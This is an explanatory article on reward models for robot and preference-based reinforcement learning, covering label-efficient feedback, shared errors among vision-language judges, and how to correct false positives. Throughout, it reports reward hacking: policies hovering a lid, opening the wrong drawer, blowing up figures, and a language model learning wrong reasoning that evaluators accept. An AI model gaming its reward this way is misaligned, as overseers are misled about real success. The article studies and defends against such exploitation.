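Many systems ask people which of two clips is better, since this is often easier than giving an absolute score. In *Preference VLM*, Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues (2025) let a vision-language model answer most of these comparisons and sent some of the uncertain ones to an annotator. They tested the method, PrefVLM, on five simulated MetaWorld tasks, such as opening a drawer.

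The system draws pairs of 50-step clips from the replay buffer. Its vision-language model, LIV, is of the older type that scores the similarity between an image and the instruction. PrefVLM adds up the scores over each clip and labels the clip with the higher total as the better one. A separate reward model then learns from the labels. If it gives the two clips total rewards *R*₀ and *R*₁, it predicts that the second is better with probability

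exp(*R*₁) / (exp(*R*₀) + exp(*R*₁)).

To decide which machine labels to trust, PrefVLM measures how far each one departs from the reward model's prediction, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For a label that names one clip as the winner, this is −ln *P*, where *P* is the probability that the reward model gave to that clip. PrefVLM then sorts the pairs with two thresholds:

- If the divergence is below the lower threshold, it keeps the machine label.
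- If the divergence is above 3 ln 10, or about 6.9, it reverses the label without asking anyone. This happens when the reward model gave the named clip a probability below one in a thousand.
- Pairs in between count as uncertain, and the annotator labels a random selection of them, within a fixed budget.

PrefVLM's lower threshold includes an allowance that shrinks over time, so the system accepts machine labels more readily at the start. It treats uncertainty as partial disagreement between two models rather than as entropy. When the reward model is evenly split over a pair, the divergence is only ln 2, or about 0.69, and PrefVLM keeps the machine label if the lower threshold is higher than that.

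The annotator's answers also improve the vision-language model. PrefVLM leaves the original network unchanged and trains small extra layers on top of its image and text outputs. These layers learn from the annotator's comparisons and from predicting the robot's action from the images before and after it, which needs no labels. Without the action prediction task, success rates rose at first and later fell. Ghosh and colleagues think this happened because the annotator's early answers covered the behaviour of a weak policy and stopped being a good guide once the policy had changed.

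PrefVLM with 1,000 annotator labels performed as well as PEBBLE with 2,000. PEBBLE relies on the annotator for every comparison. Machine labels alone produced no meaningful success, and filtering them without any annotator helped little.

*Reducing Oracle Feedback with Vision-Language Embeddings for Preference-Based RL* (Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues, 2026) extended the work to eight MetaWorld tasks under the name ROVED. The filter and the extra layers are essentially the same, so the two papers are not independent evidence. The ROVED project page gives the number of labels for four of the tasks.

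| Task | ROVED | PEBBLE, for similar performance | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closing a door | 1,000 | 2,000 | 50% |
| Closing a window | 1,000 | 2,000 | 50% |
| Pressing a button | 1,500 | 4,000 | 62.5% |
| Opening a drawer | 5,000 | 25,000 | 80% |

Reusing the extra layers from a related task increased the savings. PrefVLM then needed 500 labels instead of 2,000, and ROVED needed as few as 2,500 instead of 25,000, hence the claimed savings of 75 to 90%. These figures appear to leave out the labels used for the first task.

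It isn't clear how much of the saving comes from asking about uncertain pairs. In both papers, a version that asked about random pairs still did better than PEBBLE with the same number of labels, though worse than the full method, so some of the benefit must come from the vision-language model. The random version also lacked the filter for bad machine labels, so its gap from the full method combines the effects of better questions and cleaner training data. Neither paper tried asking about the highest-scoring clips.

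### Who gave the answers

The 2025 paper calls PrefVLM's labels "human feedback", but most likely a program generated them from the simulator's own reward. The paper describes no annotators, labelling interface or user study, and the 2026 paper refers instead to an "oracle", which it says may be a person or a vision-language model. The scale of the experiments also suggests a program. PEBBLE, one of the baselines, used 25,000 labels for the drawer task in each of five training runs, or 125,000 comparisons in total. In *DAPPER*, Kadokawa, Frey and colleagues (2025) found that people took about seven seconds on average to compare robot videos. At that rate, labelling for this one baseline on one task would have taken some 240 hours.

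If so, the savings assume an annotator who is always right and can always decide. People can't always decide, and they probably have the most trouble with the pairs that an uncertainty rule selects. Kadokawa and colleagues asked five people to compare 105 pairs of videos of a four-legged robot and say which was closer to a reference video. For the most closely matched pairs, they answered "can't decide" about 60% of the time. If that rate applied to PrefVLM's uncertain pairs, it would need 2.5 times as many questions to get the same number of usable answers, which would more than cancel a twofold saving. PEBBLE would also lose some answers, and PrefVLM's uncertain pairs aren't necessarily closely matched, so the true effect could be much smaller.

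Judging single episodes has the same problem. Chen had one person label 200 clips from public robot datasets, and the outcome was unclear in 65 of them. A probability of 0.5 is a sensible output from a reward model for such a clip, but asking a person about it may take up their time without producing a label.

ROVED was also tested on a subset of the tasks with Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro as the annotator. Using 10,000 Gemini labels, it matched or beat a method that asked Gemini about every pair and used 20,000. Gemini makes mistakes, so this is some evidence that ROVED still reduces the number of labels needed when some of them are wrong. A test with people would be needed to show how many hours the method saves them.

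### Confident errors

Uncertainty sampling depends on wrong answers coming with low confidence. Otherwise, a filter like PrefVLM's can miss them. If the vision-language model and the reward model both favor the wrong clip, their divergence is low and the system accepts the label without asking the annotator. The reward model could easily have learned the same mistake, since it was trained mostly on machine labels. If the two models strongly disagree, the system reverses the label to match the reward model, again without asking the annotator.

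Kadokawa and colleagues tried using GPT-5 in place of a human annotator. Because vision-language models rarely answer that they can't tell two clips apart, the researchers told it to estimate the robot's height and tilt in each frame, and to answer "can't decide" unless a statistical test found a difference. Even so, when it did decide between clips from a single policy, it was correct only 61.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

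Their own method, DAPPER, raised the accuracy to 84.7% by changing the questions. It trains a new policy from scratch after each reward model update, so that the clips differ more. It also favours pairs that the annotator can probably tell apart, which is in a sense the opposite of asking about the closest cases. A second model learns to predict which pairs the annotator can tell apart from earlier "can't decide" answers. Kadokawa and colleagues found that favouring easy pairs too strongly made the questions less varied and less useful, although most of their tests used a simulated annotator.

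Vision-language models that judge single attempts can have a more specific bias toward answering "success" when the evidence is ambiguous. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 of these models on 2,197 robot attempts from 14 public sources, and the best had an average balanced accuracy of 0.77. The researchers found the bias when they read the reasoning of one strong model, Gemma-4-31B-it. More reasoning didn't help, and wrong answers tended to come with longer reasoning, so length might be a useful sign of doubt.

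If a reward model for the lid task had this bias, many unclear episodes would get top scores instead of scores near 0.5. An entropy rule would miss them, but reviewing the top-scoring episodes could catch them.

The probabilities can also become less accurate when the robot or the setting changes. RoboJev's average gap between predicted and actual success rates was 0.032 on the robot arm it had trained on, but 0.148 on new robots and in new laboratories. In the new settings its probabilities were often too low, so episodes it scored near 0.5 were more likely to be successes than those scores implied. Choosing questions by entropy would then spend many of them on episodes that aren't the most uncertain. Chen recommends checking the probabilities against local labels before choosing a threshold.

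### When several models share a mistake

Disagreement rules assume that at least one model will get a difficult case right. *Human-Corrected Labels Learning* (2025), for example, asks people to correct image labels only where several vision-language models disagree. The assumption is often reasonable because different models make different mistakes. For every pair of judges, Navasardyan and colleagues divided the number of attempts that both got wrong by the number that at least one got wrong. The average overlap was 0.28, where 1 would mean identical errors.

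Still, the errors are far from independent. If two judges each failed on a random quarter of the attempts, their overlap would be about 0.14. The two best judges each fail on roughly a quarter, but their overlap was 0.27. All eleven models other than the two that almost always answered "failure" were wrong on the same 59 attempts. A majority vote of the best three scored 0.78, and the best one alone scored 0.76. The vote scored only 0.55 on assembly tasks, where, as with a hovering lid, success can depend on whether two parts are touching.

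Those 59 attempts are less than 3% of the total, but nobody had trained a policy to produce them. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a language model learned to solve school mathematics problems with the combined verdict of several evaluators as its reward. Its accuracy improved at first, then fell while the reward kept rising. The model had found forms of wrong reasoning that most of the evaluators accepted, so a rule that flags disagreement between evaluators would have caught little by then.

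A simple decomposition explains why. Write the score that model *k* gives episode *x* as

*r*ₖ(*x*) = *r*(*x*) + *c*(*x*) + *e*ₖ(*x*),

where *r* is the correct score, *c* the error common to all the models and *e*ₖ the error particular to model *k*. Averaging many models shrinks the *e*ₖ terms but leaves *c* untouched. The variance between models depends only on the *e*ₖ terms, so it carries no direct information about *c*. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) develops this argument formally and concludes that common errors which vary from one response to another remain exploitable after averaging.

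More varied ensembles help somewhat. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023) found that ensembles of text reward models generalised better when the models had been pretrained from different random seeds than when only their fine-tuning seeds differed. Both kinds of ensemble beat a single reward model, but neither eliminated exploitation. In the robot tests, three sizes of Qwen3-VL had error overlaps of 0.36 to 0.46, above the average for all pairs of models. A developer who wants disagreement to reveal mistakes should therefore prefer models from different families, or give one of them another camera view.

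Agreement between models from different families doesn't prove that a label is correct either. Chen trained RoboJev partly on labels from GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol. He kept only cases where both models gave the same answer with high confidence, and dropped any where Claude Opus 5.5 had also judged the case and disagreed. He warns that errors shared by the models may remain.

### Dividing the labels between rules

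A mixed rule avoids relying on any one of these signals. The system could add information gain to the combination of score and distance that Reddy and colleagues suggested,

*a*(*x*) = *w*₁*p̄*(*x*) + *w*₂*I*(*x*) + *w*₃*d*(*x*),

where *d*(*x*) is the distance from episode *x* to the nearest one a person has labelled, and the weights *w* set the importance of high score, information gain and novelty. But the three quantities have different scales, and a poor choice of weights could let one of them take every label. Giving each a fixed share of the budget is easier to control.

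A budget of 20 labels might be split into five for the top-scoring episodes, seven for those with the largest information gain, four for novel episodes and four for episodes chosen at random from those the reward model accepted. In the worked example, the five top-scoring episodes would include about four look-alikes. If every model in the ensemble made the same mistake, the information-gain labels would miss it, but the top-scoring and random labels could still find it. The random labels also give an estimate of precision, but at four per round a useful estimate would take many rounds, and the policy would be changing in the meantime. None of the experiments above tested this mixture, so the split is only a starting point.

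Novelty depends on how the system measures distance. If it uses the same image features as the reward model, a lid hovering over the pot may look almost identical to one resting on it. Once a person has labelled one real success, the system would then treat hovering lids as familiar and move them down the list. Features from a side camera could distinguish the two.

In some uncertain cases, it may help to give the model a closer view of the image before asking a person. Navasardyan and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash first mark the part of the image that would settle the outcome, then judge a crop of that area. This corrected 223 wrong answers but introduced 160 new ones, raising average balanced accuracy from 0.773 to 0.797. A system could judge both the full and the cropped view and ask a person to label the cases where the two answers differ.

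Keeping some of the review budget in reserve also helps. In *ACT as Human* (2025), a study of data labelling, people checked only the cases that a model had flagged as suspicious, and the model missed some errors. Adding 10% to the review budget nearly closed the resulting performance gap on four of six datasets. For the lid robot, the use of the spare labels could depend on the first answers. If most of the five top-scoring episodes are failures, the spare labels should go to more of the top group. If all five are real successes, they should go to the ambiguous cases.

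## What has to change once a person finds a false positive?

Suppose a reviewer opens one of the 475 hovering-lid episodes that the reward model accepted late in the lid example, and marks it as a failure. The replay buffer still holds that episode with a reward of 1, along with 474 others whose rewards nobody has questioned. The reward model is still just as likely to accept the next hovering lid. Training has also used all of these rewards to update the policy and the value estimates, which are predictions of future reward that many training algorithms use to judge each action.

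Correcting the reward on that one episode is easy but has almost no effect. The batch contained 500 episodes with a hovering lid, so correcting one lowers their average reward only from 0.950 to 0.948.

### Changing the reward model

The label affects future attempts only if it is added to the reward model's training data. One rejected episode can supply many examples. If the reward model scores single images, a "no" on the whole attempt usually makes every frame a negative example, while a "yes" applies only to the frames after the lid went on. The exception is an attempt that succeeds but is then undone, for example when the arm knocks the lid off again, so reviewers need a way to mark when that happened.

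A few corrections can still have little effect when the older data far outnumbers them. In *PAKT* (2026), robots learn tasks such as inserting a memory module into its slot, and each task's success classifier trains on about 1,500 positive and 3,000 negative images. One new image would be about 0.02% of that set. A developer can sample corrected images more often during training, but if there are only a few, the classifier may memorise them. In VICE-RAQ, a person's "no" adds nothing to the training data.

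*PAKT* has the user record near misses before training starts, such as a module that sits at an angle or touches the wrong slot. The classifier then stays fixed while the policy trains. This covers the mistakes the user anticipated, but if someone finds a new one during training, the developer has to stop the run and retrain the classifier.

The score also has to fall far enough. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, give a simple rule for this. It applies to training that maximises reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting policy, with the strength of the penalty set by a number β. When the penalty is strong, the share *p*(*c*) of episodes with outcome *c* changes according to

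d log *p*(*c*) / d(1/β) = E[*r* | *c*] − E[*r*],

where E[*r* | *c*] is the average reward for that outcome and E[*r*] the average over all the starting policy's episodes. An outcome therefore becomes more common if it scores above the average, even when real successes score higher still.

In the main test, a simulated robot had to open the middle drawer but sometimes opened the upper one instead. The reward model from *Robometer* (2026) gave successes an average score of 0.64 and wrong-drawer failures 0.61, compared with 0.32 across all episodes. After training on these scores, the rates of success and wrong-drawer failure had both risen by about ten percentage points, so anyone watching only the success rate would have thought that training was going well.

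In the batch of 1,000 lid attempts where the look-alikes scored 0.97, the average score over all attempts was about 0.1. Even if retraining lowered the look-alikes' score to 0.3, they would still be above that average, so by this rule further training would make them more common.

### Rescoring past experience

Once the reward model rejects hovering lids, new attempts get the right reward, but those already in the replay buffer keep their old one. This matters in off-policy learning, where a policy keeps learning from attempts by its earlier versions. Developers often train robots this way because each real attempt takes so long. Suppose the robot makes 100 more hovering attempts after the correction, and all of them get 0. The buffer now holds 600 hovering lids with an average reward of 0.79, so the policy continues to learn that hovering earns a high reward.

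The standard remedy comes from *PEBBLE* (2021), the comparison-based method used as the baseline for PrefVLM. Each time new human answers change the reward model, PEBBLE uses the updated model to rescore the whole replay buffer and overwrites the old rewards. Without rescoring, two nearly identical actions can have different rewards because the robot took them on different days, and the value estimates have to fit both. In a test with a simulated four-legged robot, the policy learned better with rescoring.

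PEBBLE also gives an early example of people preventing exploitation with feedback during training. A simulated two-legged walker trained on a hand-written reward formula learned to walk on one leg, while a policy trained on 200 human comparisons used both. The example shows that human feedback can convey what a formula leaves out, but it doesn't test how well PEBBLE repairs a learned reward that a policy has already exploited.

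Developers still use full rescoring. In *Balancing Multiple Objectives in Urban Traffic Control* (2026), a system that learns from a language model's preferences rescores every stored step after each reward model update. The review *Advances in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls the burden of this relabelling the approach's main limitation. At RoboJev's quarter of a second per episode, rescoring 10,000 stored episodes would take about 42 minutes. If the policy needs a separate score for each of 100 steps per episode, rescoring them would take nearly three days. A system could save time by rescoring episodes only when training draws them from the buffer, as long as it records which version of the reward model produced each score.

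Rescoring can also spread a bad correction. If the retrained model has learned to reject any image with the arm close to the pot, one pass through the buffer relabels most of the stored successes as failures. To prevent this, developers can first test the new model on successes that a person has confirmed. They should also let human labels override the model's scores, or the next pass may accept the episode that the reviewer rejected.

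When a false positive has ended an episode, correcting the reward is not enough. In *Robometer*'s set-up, an episode ends as soon as the predicted probability of success passes 0.6. The policy gets −1 for each step and 0 for the successful one, and an attempt with no detected success runs for 240 steps. Ignoring any extra reward for progress, an episode that ends with a false success at step 60 totals −59. Changing its last reward from 0 to −1 makes the total −60, which is far better than −240. The policy would still gain by hovering, because hovering appears to end the penalties. The developer also has to change the episode's record from "finished" to "cut short", so that training counts the penalties that would have followed.

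### What the policy and its value estimates retain

With algorithms such as PPO, which learn from the latest batch of episodes and then discard it, there is little or no old experience to rescore. The policy and its value estimates still carry what they learned from the old reward, however. A value estimate typically learns by moving towards the target

*y* = *r* + γ*Q*(*s*′, *a*′),

where *r* is the reward for the current step, γ is a number slightly below 1 that discounts later rewards, and *Q*(*s*′, *a*′) is the current estimate for the next situation and action. If γ is 0.99 and hovering earns 1 at the end, a step 50 moves earlier gets a value of about 0.61 when the policy reliably goes on to hover. Setting the final reward to 0 does not change that earlier target directly. The estimate for the last step has to fall first, then the one before it, and so on back to the start. If training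 stops too early, the policy may still carry the lid towards the hovering position because the values along the way are too high.

The policy may also have stopped trying anything except the behavior that earned the false reward. If it hovers in every attempt and hovering now earns 0, every attempt gets the same reward, so the rewards don't show which changes would improve the policy. Developers can resume training from a copy saved before the exploitation began, or start again.

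The best evidence on restarting the policy comes from language models. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of training. In each round they collected new preferences on the latest policy's answers to 1,000 instructions, retrained the reward model and trained the policy on it. A larger reward model provided the preferences instead of human labellers. Restarting the policy from its original version each round was robust, whereas policies that carried over earlier training often failed to recover after exploiting the reward model.

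The researchers also found that training the reward model on labels from every round worked far better than using only the latest round's labels or a fixed-size sample from all rounds. This makes sense for the lid task too, since a reward model trained only on the newest corrections could start rewarding an old trick again. For most methods, the gains shrank after three rounds, and some exploitation remained after four rounds with every method.

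A robot developer may be reluctant to restart training because each attempt takes real time, but an off-policy system can train a fresh policy on the rescored buffer. The robot then needs fewer new attempts than it did the first time, though it still needs some because the buffer contains only what earlier policies did.

### Whether the correction teaches the concept

A policy may stop using a trick while the reward model remains wrong about the task. Stuart Armstrong's 2026 experiment with "Humans", a simple video game, shows how this can happen. Small figures enter from the left, and the player saves them by getting them off the right side of the screen. One key makes the leading figure drill through an obstacle. Another makes it explode, killing it and any others nearby. Each rescue lengthens a yellow score bar at the top, and each explosion puts a large frowning face, also yellow, on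 top of the bar.

Armstrong trained a reward model to recognise rescues, using the ten frames before and after each one in recordings of good play. It was almost perfect on held-out recordings, but it mostly responded to the bar getting longer. When he edited the images so that the bar grew without a rescue, the model often classified them as rescues. The frowning face put a lot of yellow in the same place as the bar and scored higher than a real rescue, so the policy learned to blow everyone up.

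To detect the problem, Armstrong trained a classifier to distinguish the policy's highest-scoring events from the highest-scoring events in the original recordings. It separated them almost at once, but took longer to distinguish images from different levels of the game. This difference in speed is a reason to check for exploitation but doesn't prove it, since the policy might have found a new way to succeed. Armstrong mentions showing the events to a person, but he wanted to see how far the system could get without human help. He added the policy's high-scoring events to the training data as negatives and retrained the reward model. The resulting policy drilled constantly, which is close to the best way to play.

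He also combined the old and corrected reward models in several ways. Using the lower of the two scores saved almost everyone, but a weighted average that gave the old model more weight was disastrous. A developer who isn't sure about a correction could therefore keep both models and use the lower score, if they can tolerate the extra false negatives.

A reader then reran the experiment and posted the results. The reader tested the reward model on edited images in which either the bar grew without a rescue or a rescue happened without the bar growing. Adding negatives barely changed the score for the bar alone, which went from 0.578 to 0.597, and the score for the rescue alone stayed near zero. This held for any number of negatives up to 720, the number Armstrong had used. The corrected model no longer rewarded explosions, but it still rewarded a longer bar instead of a rescue.

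The reader attributes this to the negatives coming from actual play, where a rescue always makes the bar grow. Rejecting more explosions cannot show that a rescue counts without the bar. The reader therefore constructed images in which a rescue happened while the bar stayed still, and labelled them as successes. As few as 40 of these images began to shift the reward model towards the rescue itself. The score for the bar alone fell from 0.516 to 0.191, although none of the added labels marked a growing bar without a rescue as a failure. All these scores came from levels that the reward model had not trained on.

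This is an informal result from one person in a toy game. The starting scores of 0.578 and 0.516 roughly show how much the model varies between runs, and the fall to 0.191 is much larger than that difference. But editing a score bar is a very clean test, and few cues in a kitchen are as easy to remove.

For the lid robot, the equivalent mistake would be to collect only images of hovering lids in which the arm is to the left of the pot. The reward model could learn to reject images with the arm on the left and still accept hovering lids when the arm is on the right. To prevent this, a person can leave the arm in place, lower the lid onto the pot by hand, and add an image of the result as a success. The two images then differ in little except the gap between the lid and the pot, which is what the reward model needs to learn about.

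Changing the instruction also creates such pairs. When Lee and colleagues built RoboReward's training data, they matched successful videos with instructions the robot had not fulfilled, for example pairing a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot with an instruction to put it on a shelf. A rejected episode could instead get an instruction that it does fulfil. The hovering-lid video fails "put the lid on the pot" but fulfils "hold the lid above the pot", and training on both labels would push the reward model to use the text as well as the video.

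### What failures in the prompt can do

Reward models built on large vision-language models offer a quicker option, which is to put examples of failure in the prompt. Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, tested this as part of their argument that robot reward models see too little bad behaviour. They first compared three reward models with human judgements:

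- ReWind learns from successful demonstrations and from artificial failures made by altering them.
- GVL prompts a general vision-language model, in this case GPT-5, to score video frames in random order.
- Dopamine is a vision-language model fine-tuned to predict progress, and it also receives an image of the goal.

The human judgements came from RoboArena, a project in which evaluators at several sites run robot policies and score each attempt from 0 to 100. The researchers used 723 tasks, each with two to six attempts from similar starting positions. For every pair of attempts with different human scores, they checked whether the reward model ranked them in the same order as the evaluators had. Guessing would give an accuracy of 0.5.

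On the 427 pick-and-place tasks, the three models' accuracy was between 0.72 and 0.77. It fell to the low to mid 0.60s for turning objects to a new position and for pouring. On the 47 tool-use tasks, such as wiping a whiteboard, it was between 0.52 and 0.62, so the worst model did little better than chance.

Tian and colleagues conclude that reward models systematically score bad behaviour too high. The accuracy figures alone can't establish this, because they treat ranking a good attempt too low and ranking a bad one too high as the same error. Two recorded failures are more direct evidence. In one, a robot had to lift a lid and put it on a table without hitting a bowl. The lid hit the bowl, but all three models still gave high rewards. In the other, nuts spilled outside a plate while the scores from GVL and ReWind kept rising.

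The researchers then gave GVL three kinds of information about failures, without retraining it. First, a language model condensed the evaluators' comments on each task into general descriptions, for example that the robot grasps the right object but doesn't let go. These descriptions made little or no difference. Adding images from real failure videos improved accuracy by about 8% on simple tasks such as picking, placing and pushing, where failures tend to be easy to see, but didn't help with tool use.

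Adding a score for each moment of a failed attempt helped even on the hardest tasks, with gains of about 10% for tool use and pouring. GVL generated these scores. For each pair of attempts that a human evaluator had compared, the researchers had GVL score both ten times and kept a set whose totals agreed with the human preference. They then put the scores for the worse attempt into the prompt as an example. One human comparison therefore produced a sequence of labels, although the timing of each penalty came from the model.

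These gains are useful but modest. A 10% gain on tool use would still leave more than a quarter of the pairs in the wrong order. The failure examples also came from the same tasks GVL was tested on, so the results are limited evidence about new tasks. When testing Dopamine, Tian and colleagues removed the episode that supplied the goal image, but they don't describe doing the same for GVL's failure examples. If those episodes stayed in, some of the gain may come from GVL having already been shown the attempts it was ranking. The experiments also don't test whether a policy trained on the improved scores would exploit them less.

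Tian and colleagues argue that measuring a reward model's uncertainty can't replace collecting failures, because developers can't use data with only successes to measure how often the model accepts failures. The human evaluators managed without information about force and touch, which counters the objection that video lacks it. Tian and colleagues want laboratories to stop throwing away the failures that ordinary operation produces. For a team that already reviews episodes, this would mean keeping each rejected video with the reviewer's reason for rejecting it.

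### Choosing a remedy

Raising the acceptance threshold is the easiest correction. It takes seconds and needs no new training data, but it works only if the false positives score lower than the real successes. In the earlier batch, 40 look-alikes and 10 real successes scored 0.97, and 60 ambiguous attempts, half of them successful, scored near 0.5. With a threshold of 0.4, the reward model accepts all 110 attempts, of which 40 are real successes, for a precision of 36%. With a threshold of 0.9, the model accepts 50 attempts, of which 10 are real successes. Precision drops to 20%, and the policy loses the reward for three quarters of its successes.

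The same thing can happen with real reward models. In one set of drawer episodes, Luo and colleagues found that *Robometer*'s threshold of 0.6 accepted 89% of wrong-drawer failures but only 73% of successes. In another set, a randomly chosen success scored above a randomly chosen wrong-drawer failure only 37% of the time, so raising the threshold would tend to reject successes first. Raising the threshold is more useful against failures that barely pass, such as a lid resting half on the rim that scores 0.65 when proper successes score 0.95. Demo2Reward's rewritten instructions similarly increased false negatives.

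Adding examples to the prompt is the next quickest change, and a developer can remove them if they do harm. But they make every query longer, and a prompt holds only so many. Retraining takes more work but can use hundreds of corrections. It is probably the better choice when the same kind of mistake keeps appearing in different forms, or when the reward model is a small classifier that has no prompt. Rescoring is still necessary after either change because the old rewards are still in the buffer.

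Luo and colleagues also tested remedies that need no human labels. Training more gently only delayed the problem, since wrong-drawer failures grew steadily as the policy moved away from its starting point. They also tried withholding the reward whenever another object moved, but this failed on the drawer task because successful attempts also nudged the other drawers. Changing the images worked. After each attempt, their system copied the simulator's state, returned every object that the instruction did not name to its original place, rendered the images again and gave those to *Robometer*. An attempt that had opened only the upper drawer now appeared to have achieved nothing. The table gives the change in each outcome after training, in percentage points.

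| Reward used in training | Successes | Wrong-drawer failures |
|---|---|---|
| *Robometer*'s success score | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| *Robometer*'s progress score, with the episode ending above 0.6 | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| *Robometer*'s success score on the re-rendered images | +14.1 | +1.9 |
| The simulator's own record of task completion | +13.9 | +1.6 |

The original score had raised wrong-object stacks from 20% to 69% on a stacking task, and the re-rendered score eliminated them. On a real robot arm, policies trained in simulation on the re-rendered score opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of trials, compared with 24.2% for those trained on the original score.

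The method needs a simulator during training, and it removes only the credit for moving the wrong object. A hovering lid would still pass, because the lid is the object named in the instruction and it stays where the robot is holding it. To correct this, the reward model needs labelled pairs of hovering and resting lids, or a camera view that shows the gap.

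## What does human feedback during training add to review afterwards?

Someone who reviews recordings after a run may find that the policy spent hundreds of episodes holding a lid above the pot, a position the reward model accepts. A person who gives feedback during training can act sooner, and the effect depends on the kind of feedback. If they label such an episode a failure and add it to the reward model's training data, later hovering lids should score lower. If they press a "bad" button, they reduce the reward for that one attempt. If they take the controls and lower the lid onto the pot, they give the policy an example of better actions.

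Only the label corrects the reward model. After the button press or the takeover, the reward model still counts a hovering lid as a success. Researchers call all three "human feedback", so saying that human feedback improved a robot doesn't tell readers whether its reward model became more accurate.

### Labels that keep up with the policy

The classic argument for labelling throughout training comes from work on video games. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained a reward model on comparisons of an agent's behaviour while the agent trained on that reward model. They normally collected comparisons throughout training. When they collected them only at the beginning, the agent did poorly. In Pong, where two players bat a ball back and forth and score when the other misses, it sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to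 win them, which led to extremely long volleys.

Christiano and colleagues explain that an agent meets new situations as it learns, so a reward model trained only on the early ones captures only part of the true reward. A beginner at Pong misses most balls, so comparisons of its play would mainly train the reward model to prefer hitting the ball to missing it. That preference is correct, but it includes no reward for a winning shot, which a beginner hardly ever plays.

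The lid robot could get stuck in the same way. While it still fumbles the grasp, labels would teach the reward model that a lid in the gripper is better than a lid on the table. Once the policy has mastered the grasp, the reward model would give it no incentive to let go. The Pong result shows that early labels were not enough for that agent, but not how often people have to add new ones.

In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) first trained an agent to imitate expert players. They then used both comparisons and demonstrations to train a reward model, which let the agent improve on the imitation. Because Atari games keep score, the researchers could measure real performance and use the score to generate simulated preferences. Demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance, which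 the researchers explain by saying that demonstrations let people communicate more efficiently. Starting with a competent agent may also make the comparisons more useful, since people judge good play from the beginning.

### What a live "good" stands for

When a person praises or criticises an agent as it acts, the developer has to decide what that feedback measures. *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (DeepMind Interactive Agents Team, 2022) notes that earlier researchers made different choices. Pilarski and colleagues, who trained the controller of a prosthesis, treated the feedback as reward. Knox and Stone treated it as value, a judgement that already includes where the action will lead. MacGlashan and colleagues treated it as advantage, which measures how much better an action is than what the policy would usually do.

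Whether the developer treats praise as reward, value or advantage affects what the lid robot learns. If praise is reward and the person praises every approach to the pot, the robot can collect more by approaching repeatedly than by finishing. If praise is value, the robot only has to pick the action with the highest predicted praise, and adding up praise over time would count future reward twice. If praise is advantage, it should fade as the policy improves, because an action that the policy always takes is no longer better than usual. If the developer treated this fading praise as reward, the robot would learn that a good action had become worthless.

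Praise of this last kind also goes out of date. "Better than usual" depends on how good the policy was at the time, whereas a label like "the lid is not on the pot" stays true of the recording. Old praise in a replay buffer can therefore give a later policy the wrong training signal, even if the person was right when they gave it.

Live praise or criticism does not change the reward for attempts that nobody watches, unless the developer also adds that feedback to the reward model's training data.

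### Five million marks on recordings

The Interactive Agents Team collected judgements of this sort on a large scale, but people made them while watching recordings. The agents acted in the Playhouse, a simulated 3D environment with furnished rooms and toys. One player, the setter, gives instructions or asks questions, and another, the solver, carries them out or answers them. The team first trained an agent to imitate people playing the solver, then had people act as setters for it in five-minute episodes.

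In some episodes a second person, the co-pilot, watched the agent's first-person view. When the agent clearly failed, the co-pilot took over, completed the task and handed control back. During a takeover, the software fed the co-pilot's actions to the agent as if they were its own previous actions, so its memory stayed consistent with what had happened.

Raters then scanned the recordings and clicked wherever the solver had moved towards the goal or away from it. If the instruction was to put an orange duck on the bedroom shelf, picking up the duck and entering the bedroom counted as progress. Picking up something else, wandering into another room or knocking things over counted as regress. The raters left 5,104,000 marks on 364,690 episodes, or about 14 per episode. Each episode had only 1.2 raters on average, so most judgements could not be compared with a second rater's.

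The team had raters mark moments within an episode because whole episodes are hard to compare. A person might ask for a row of yellow fruit in one episode, and in another, set in a different room, ask what colour a chest is. Moments within one episode share the same room and instructions, so a rater can more easily tell whether the later one is better.

### From marks to a reward

The reward model, called inter-temporal Bradley–Terry, turns the marks into comparisons between moments. It learns a utility *U*(*t*), a single number for how well things stand at time *t*, given everything seen and said so far. For two moments *t*₁ and *t*₂, with *t*₂ the later one, the training loss depends on the marks between them:

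- If all the marks are positive, the loss is −ln σ(*U*(*t*₂) − *U*(*t*₁)), where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + exp(−*z*)). This pushes the later utility up.
- If all the marks are negative, the two utilities swap places in the formula, which pushes the later utility down.
- If there are no marks, the loss is *C*(*U*(*t*₂) − *U*(*t*₁))², which keeps the utility steady. The constant *C* sets its weight.
- If there are marks of both signs, training skips the pair.

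Suppose the solver picks up a lid at 10 seconds, drops it at 20, picks it up again at 25 and puts it on the pot at 35. A rater marks the drop as negative and the other three events as positive. Only the first pickup happens between 5 and 15 seconds, so *U* should be higher at 15. Only the drop happens between 15 and 22 seconds, so *U* should fall. There are two positive marks between 22 and 40 seconds, so *U* should rise again. There is one mark of each sign between 5 and 22 seconds, so that pair provides no training signal.

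The reward for each step is the change in utility, *r*ₜ = *U*(*t* + 1) − *U*(*t*). Over an episode, these changes sum to the final utility minus the initial one, so picking up a lid and dropping it again should earn no net reward if the utility returns to where it was. Discounting makes the cancellation incomplete. The team used a discount factor of 0.96 per step, so if a pickup earns 1 and a drop ten steps later earns −1, their total discounted to the time of the pickup is 1 − 0.96¹⁰, or about 0.34. A policy could in principle exploit this by repeatedly picking up and dropping the lid.

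The team also trained a reward model to predict whether a rater would leave a positive mark, a negative mark or none at each step, and used its predictions directly as the reward. In preliminary experiments, the resulting agent beat pure imitation but did significantly worse than the one trained on changes in utility. Part of the reason may be that raters click a little early or late, which affects a model that predicts marks step by step but hardly affects one that only compares moments on either side of a mark.

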